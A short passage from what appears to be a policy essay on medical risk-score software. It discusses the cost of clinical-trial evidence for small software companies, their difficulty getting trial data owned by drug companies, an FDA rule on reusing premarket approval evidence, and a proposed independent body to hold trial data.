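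The objection about cost is strongest for small companies and for treatments that nobody has tested in a large trial. Even where trials exist, a software company may be unable to get the data, which often belong to a drug company. The FDA can use some evidence from one company's premarket approval application to approve another company's device six years after the first approval, but this rule does not cover drug trials. An independent body that held the trial data, as suggested earlier, would spare small companies from negotiating for access. Meanwhile, these companies could sell the risk score as long as they did not advertise it as a guide to treatment.
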